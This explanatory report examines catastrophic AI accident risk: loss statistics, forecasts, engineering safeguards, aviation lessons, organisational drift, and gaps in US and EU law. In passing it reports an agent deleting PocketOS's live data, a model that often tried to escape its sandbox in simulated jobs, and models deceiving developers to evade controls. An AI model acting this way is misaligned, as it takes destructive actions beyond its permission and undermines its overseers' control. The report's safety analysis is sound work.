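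| Cost of the incident | If each tenfold rise in cost is 10 times rarer | If each tenfold rise in cost is 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 million | 100 a year | 100 a year |
| More than $10 million | 10 a year | 1 a year |
| More than $100 million | 1 a year | 1 in 100 years |
| More than $1 billion | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10,000 years |

Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore, as in the middle column. In that column, incidents that cost between $1 billion and $10 billion add about $230 million a year to the long-run average, the same amount as the 90 or so incidents each year that cost between $1 million and $10 million. An insurer that calculated its average from nine years without a billion-dollar loss would miss a large part of the risk.

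With complete records, an analyst could probably tell these two patterns apart within a year or two by counting the incidents above $10 million. Predicting how often billion-dollar incidents will happen is harder. Even if losses followed the middle column, records of 100 incidents would be consistent with a billion-dollar loss every 2.5 years or one every 40 years.

That range also assumes that the pattern stays the same at sizes nobody has seen. Losses could level off, since a firm can't lose more data than it has. They could also exceed what the pattern predicts, if a large enough failure disabled the people and systems that normally contain smaller ones. The owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. The one that hit the plant in March 2011 was about 14 metres high. It flooded the backup generators and led to three meltdowns.

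Financial losses are a poor measure of deaths. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion but caused few if any confirmed deaths. An accident that killed thousands of people in a poor country might be recorded as a much smaller loss.

### What have forecasters predicted?

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate how many people AI will kill, but not how. The best-known example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, publishing the results in 2023. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They exchanged arguments for months and were rewarded for persuasive ones, but the two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

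The table gives the tournament's results and some later or narrower forecasts. Group figures are medians.

| Forecaster | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Will AI cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of people within a five-year period by 2100? | Superforecasters 2.1%, AI experts 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Will AI cause extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100? | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
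| Carlsmith, 2022 | Will power-seeking AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2070? | More than 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will advances in AI cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power? | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will people's inability to control advanced AI cause the same outcome? | 10% |
| Biology and biosecurity experts, 2025 | Will people cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000, in a given year, if AI matches a top team of virologists on a test? | 1.5%, up from 0.3% without such AI |
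| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, 2026 | Will AI kill all humans within a decade? | More than 10% |

None of these forecasts gives a probability for accidents alone. Carlsmith's figure covers only AI that seeks power. The epidemic question is about what people do with AI's help. The others combine accident, misuse and takeover, or don't specify a cause.

In the tournament, superforecasters thought AI was about six times as likely to cause mass death as extinction, and experts thought it was about four times as likely. They apparently expected most AI disasters on that scale to leave survivors, which fits an accident better than a determined effort to kill everyone. This is only indirect evidence about accidents, because misuse, such as an engineered plague, would fit just as well.

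The answers also depend heavily on the wording. The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent loss of power, and asked others how likely this was to happen because humans lost control of AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet the median answer was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

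Both groups of forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This error does not necessarily mean that their estimates of the danger are also wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor think probability estimates for AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model. This criticism is strongest for takeover, which has never happened. AI accidents are now common enough for researchers to begin estimating how often the smaller ones occur, but they would still learn very little about the chance of an accidental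 nuclear war from counting deleted databases.

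## What reduces the risk, and do present rules cover it?

Engineers already know most of the measures that keep a fault from becoming a disaster, such as releasing changes in stages, limiting what a system may do, and keeping a backup that works differently. Present rules require few of them. The Californian and New York laws on catastrophic risk don't cover most accidents in which a model makes a mistake on a task it was allowed to do. European law covers more of them, but its detailed duties for high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027.

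### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | Step it interrupts | Effect in the story of the certificates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A fault reaches everyone at once | Little, unless some customers kept the old version for more than seven weeks | Most customers wait for improvements |
| Limits on an agent's actions | A mistake turns into an action | The model flags certificates but can't revoke them | People have to approve more of the work |
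| Automatic halt | The action repeats thousands of times | Revocations stop after, say, 50 in an hour | False alarms, and real forgeries stay valid for longer |
| Spare capacity | Working parts take on extra load and fail too | Little, because the spare machines need the same certificates | Equipment that usually sits idle |
| Rollback | The fault goes on doing damage | No further revocations, but the revoked certificates stay revoked | Keeping the old version ready to run |
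| Fallback that does not share the model | Service stops when the model does | Wards use paper, and repair crews get advice from elsewhere | Drills and duplicate systems |
| Tested fix | The repair causes a second failure | Engineers try new certificates on a few machines first | A longer outage |

The automatic halt would have helped the most in that story for the least money. But if attackers really had forged 1,000 certificates, the halt would have left 950 of them valid until someone approved revoking them.

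Limits on agents take little staff time if they apply only to actions that people can't undo. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 33 hours a day. If only 2 per cent of the actions are irreversible, checking those takes 40 minutes, and the reviewer is less likely to start approving them unread. Such a limit would have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's live data.

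Spare capacity fails when it shares a weakness with the rest of the system. Grid operators normally keep enough in reserve to cover the sudden loss of their largest power station. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled many power stations and gas wells in Texas at once, and the reserve was far too small. The state counted 246 deaths linked to the storm.

### What aviation has learned

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that such measures work together. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Engines, radar, training and regulation all improved over those decades, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

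One of the industry's methods is staged release based on evidence. American rules long kept most twin-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. The FAA began to allow two hours in 1985 and three hours in 1988, but only for aircraft and airlines with good records. Three-hour approval required no more than about one in-flight engine shutdown per 50,000 hours of running. At that rate, the chance of losing the second engine during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000, if the two failures are independent.

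Backups aren't always independent. In May 1983 mechanics left small rubber seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three leaked oil. The crew shut one down as a precaution, the other two then stopped, and the crew restarted the first in time to land in Miami. Airlines that fly the longer twin-engine routes now generally can't let one mechanic do the same job on both engines during the same visit, so they need a second mechanic.

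Independence is harder to arrange in software. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Language models also share many mistakes, so a hospital's safest fallback is probably a paper form or a very simple program rather than another company's model.

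Aviation now also has a good system for spreading warnings. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood similar instructions on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached those at TWA.

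The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional rule violation if the person reported it promptly. The system has received about 2 million reports.

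AI companies could copy aviation's reporting system within months, but its lessons would go out of date faster because AI companies replace their models far more often than airlines replace aircraft.

### How organisations drift

Even good safeguards can wear away. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions breaking it seems normal. This can happen without anyone being malicious or even careless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies the idea to AI companies.

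Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and every safe return made the damage look more acceptable. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in freezing weather the next morning. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and they had to show that a launch was unsafe. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

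Boeing's drift began when it put larger engines on the existing 737, instead of designing a new aircraft, to compete quickly with Airbus. Keeping the 737 also spared airlines expensive simulator training. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. Over time, Boeing gave this software more power and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.

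| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | At AI companies, in the paper's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Safety tests that might delay a release look like obstacles |
| False assurance from past success | Seals that had survived became evidence that they would survive again | Each uneventful release makes the next, more capable model seem safe |
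| Structural secrecy | Staff at Three Mile Island handled anomalies informally, so few people learned of them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Weakened oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The comparison is strongest on oversight, because anyone can check who writes and enforces the policies. It is weaker elsewhere. All three historical cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often drift leads to disaster, as the paper acknowledges. NASA's engineers could also measure a seal and compare it with the design, which allowed no erosion, whereas AI companies have few settled norms to deviate from. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell drift from ordinary learning.

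The paper proposes checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors. One clause in OpenAI's April 2025 policy looks like drift by this test, because it allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Researchers would need to compare many revisions at several companies before drawing a conclusion.

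The paper's most useful recommendation for staged releases is to require positive evidence of safety at each stage, and to give the power to halt a release to people who aren't responsible for shipping it. If a release moves to the next stage unless someone proves that it is dangerous, the company repeats NASA's reversal of the burden of proof.

Rollback also depends on who makes the decision. After the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The grounding that followed lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing about $20 billion, which helps explain why nobody wanted to order it earlier.

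### What California and New York count as a catastrophe

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), limits "catastrophic risk" to a foreseeable and material risk that meets all of these conditions:

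- The developer's model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it.
- The harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

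The last condition excludes most accidents. The law's opening findings mention malfunctions as well as malicious use, but a malfunction counts only if it leads to one of the listed acts. In the certificate story, the model was doing the job its users had given it. A person who revoked the certificates by honest mistake would not have committed murder, which requires at least a conscious disregard for life, and manslaughter isn't on the list. Calling the revocations a cyberattack would be a stretch, though a lawyer might try, since the law doesn't define the word.

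The single-incident condition excludes slow harms, however large. If a model's faulty medical advice killed a million people over a year, one conversation at a time, the deaths would not count. The law also excludes falls in share prices, so it would not apply to a stock market crash. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government too, so in most cases it would not apply to a false warning in a military system.

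Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident qualify only if they involve an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore not have to report a deletion like PocketOS's.

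The reports are confidential. From January 2027 the state will publish an annual summary without names, which may contain too little detail to help a hospital avoid repeating someone else's mistake. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a major amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act's definition of catastrophic risk is the same as California's, so it has the same gaps. An earlier version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, but the amended text has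 no such ban.

New York is stricter in other respects. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A new state office can also write rules that require further reporting, and could conceivably use that power to collect reports of near misses.

Congress may replace both laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A duty of care could cover ordinary accidents that the state laws miss, depending on how Congress worded it.

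### Is European law broader?

The EU's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models (European Commission, *Article 3*). The risk must be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. It doesn't have to involve a single incident or a listed kind of act. *Recital 110*, an explanatory note to the Act published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors among these risks.

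The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists major accidents only as an example of what signatories should consider when looking for other risks. The code is voluntary, and companies can instead show in another way that they comply with the EU AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

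Under the code, companies should consider how reliable a model is, how many people use it, how it interacts with other AI systems, and whether harm could cascade. A careful company that did this would identify risks like the certificate failure. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so the risk from an old, mediocre model used in thousands of hospitals, the kind of system that worried Marcus, might not qualify.

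The Act separately defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of certain rights, or "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Engineers can usually reverse a blackout, so a night without power across half a continent might not count if nobody was hurt and nothing was badly damaged. Under the code, companies have between 2 and 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm.

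The code also requires signatories to consider near misses when they assess their own models, but its reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents. Under a similar rule, United would not have had to tell anyone about its close call near Dulles.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include AI that helps keep electricity and water supplies safe, come closest to requiring the engineering safeguards. Developers will have to let people override or stop such systems and make them resistant to faults, and the Act suggests backups as one way to do this. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU's amendments to the Act, reported in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a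 company builds on its own general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

The table gives a plain reading of how the laws would apply to some possible events.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent hacks a power grid and 60 people die | Covered | Covered |
| A model revokes valid certificates and 60 people die | Probably outside, because the model did none of the listed things | A serious incident, and arguably a systemic risk |
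| Slightly wrong medical advice kills thousands over a year | Outside, because there is no single incident | Reportable, if the company links the deaths to its model or has good reason to suspect a link |
| Trading agents cause a crash in share prices | Outside, because lost share value doesn't count | Possibly a systemic risk, but probably not a serious incident |
| A military system gives a false warning | Outside, if the federal government was acting lawfully | Outside, because the Act exempts military uses |
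| People gradually lose skills or influence | Outside | Possibly a systemic risk, but with no incident to report |

### Companies' own thresholds

The companies' safety frameworks have much the same gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* distinguishes between harm caused when a model succeeds at something people don't want and harm caused when it fails at something they do want. The frameworks concentrate on the first kind. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in improving AI itself. It requires stronger safeguards when one of these abilities passes a threshold, but not when a model makes an error such as misreading a date format.

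There is a practical reason for this. A developer can test before release whether a model can help design a virus, but whether a mistake becomes a disaster depends largely on how a hospital or grid operator has connected the model, which the developer often can't see. The paper finds that risk management by the organisations that use frontier models is less mature than the developers' own. SB 53 does little to change this, because the frameworks it requires also focus on capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers could add thresholds for exposure, for example by slowing releases once a certain number of hospitals run the same model.

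### Slowing down

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

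Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. One likely reason is that other companies are still training models and Anthropic is continuing its own smaller-scale research. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks the best models can do grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks.

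That estimate is a poor measure of how much the delay could reduce accidents, because that depends more on how well Anthropic uses the time. Six weeks is long enough to isolate test networks properly, which Anthropic believes would have prevented its four break-ins. The 14-day wait gives testers time to notice obvious misbehaviour before a model starts helping to build its successor. They would not reliably catch subtler problems in that time, since Anthropic took seven months to discover the January 2026 break-in.

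### Outside assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). In November OpenAI followed with agreements that set the scope of work for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

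This should help with structural secrecy, because an assessor inside the company can hear a concern that never reached the executives. It also gives the assessors some independence from the company, which Boeing's arrangement with the FAA lacked. But bank examiners have legal powers, whereas these assessors need the companies' permission. Even legal powers may not be enough. A 2009 review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had often been too deferential to the banks they supervised.

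The assessors also work at the developers, so they can't see how a hospital has set up its agents. Aviation deals with this by sending independent investigators wherever an accident happens. The US National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the FAA and the airlines, and publishes its findings. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* recommends something similar for AI.

### What does waiting cost?

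Slower release also delays fixes and benefits. In one set of simulated jobs, Claude Mythos 5 often tried to escape its sandbox and its successor did not. Delaying the successor would have left customers with the more dangerous model for longer. Banks faced the same trade-off over security fixes in November.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new medical model would save 10 more lives a day than the old one, but has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious new fault. A company could release it to everyone at once, or try it on 5 per cent of patients for two weeks first. The trial would lead to about 133 extra deaths, because the other 95 per cent of patients would have to wait for the new model. If the fault would kill 3,000 people before anyone found it, the expected loss from immediate release is 60 lives, so the trial would lose more lives than it could save. If the fault would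 kill 10,000, the expected loss is 200 lives, and the trial is worthwhile, provided two weeks is long enough to reveal the fault.

A company can avoid part of this trade-off by releasing urgent fixes quickly and new abilities slowly, as software firms often try to do. This is harder with AI models, because developers usually deliver both together in one new model, so a hospital can't install the fixes without the new abilities.
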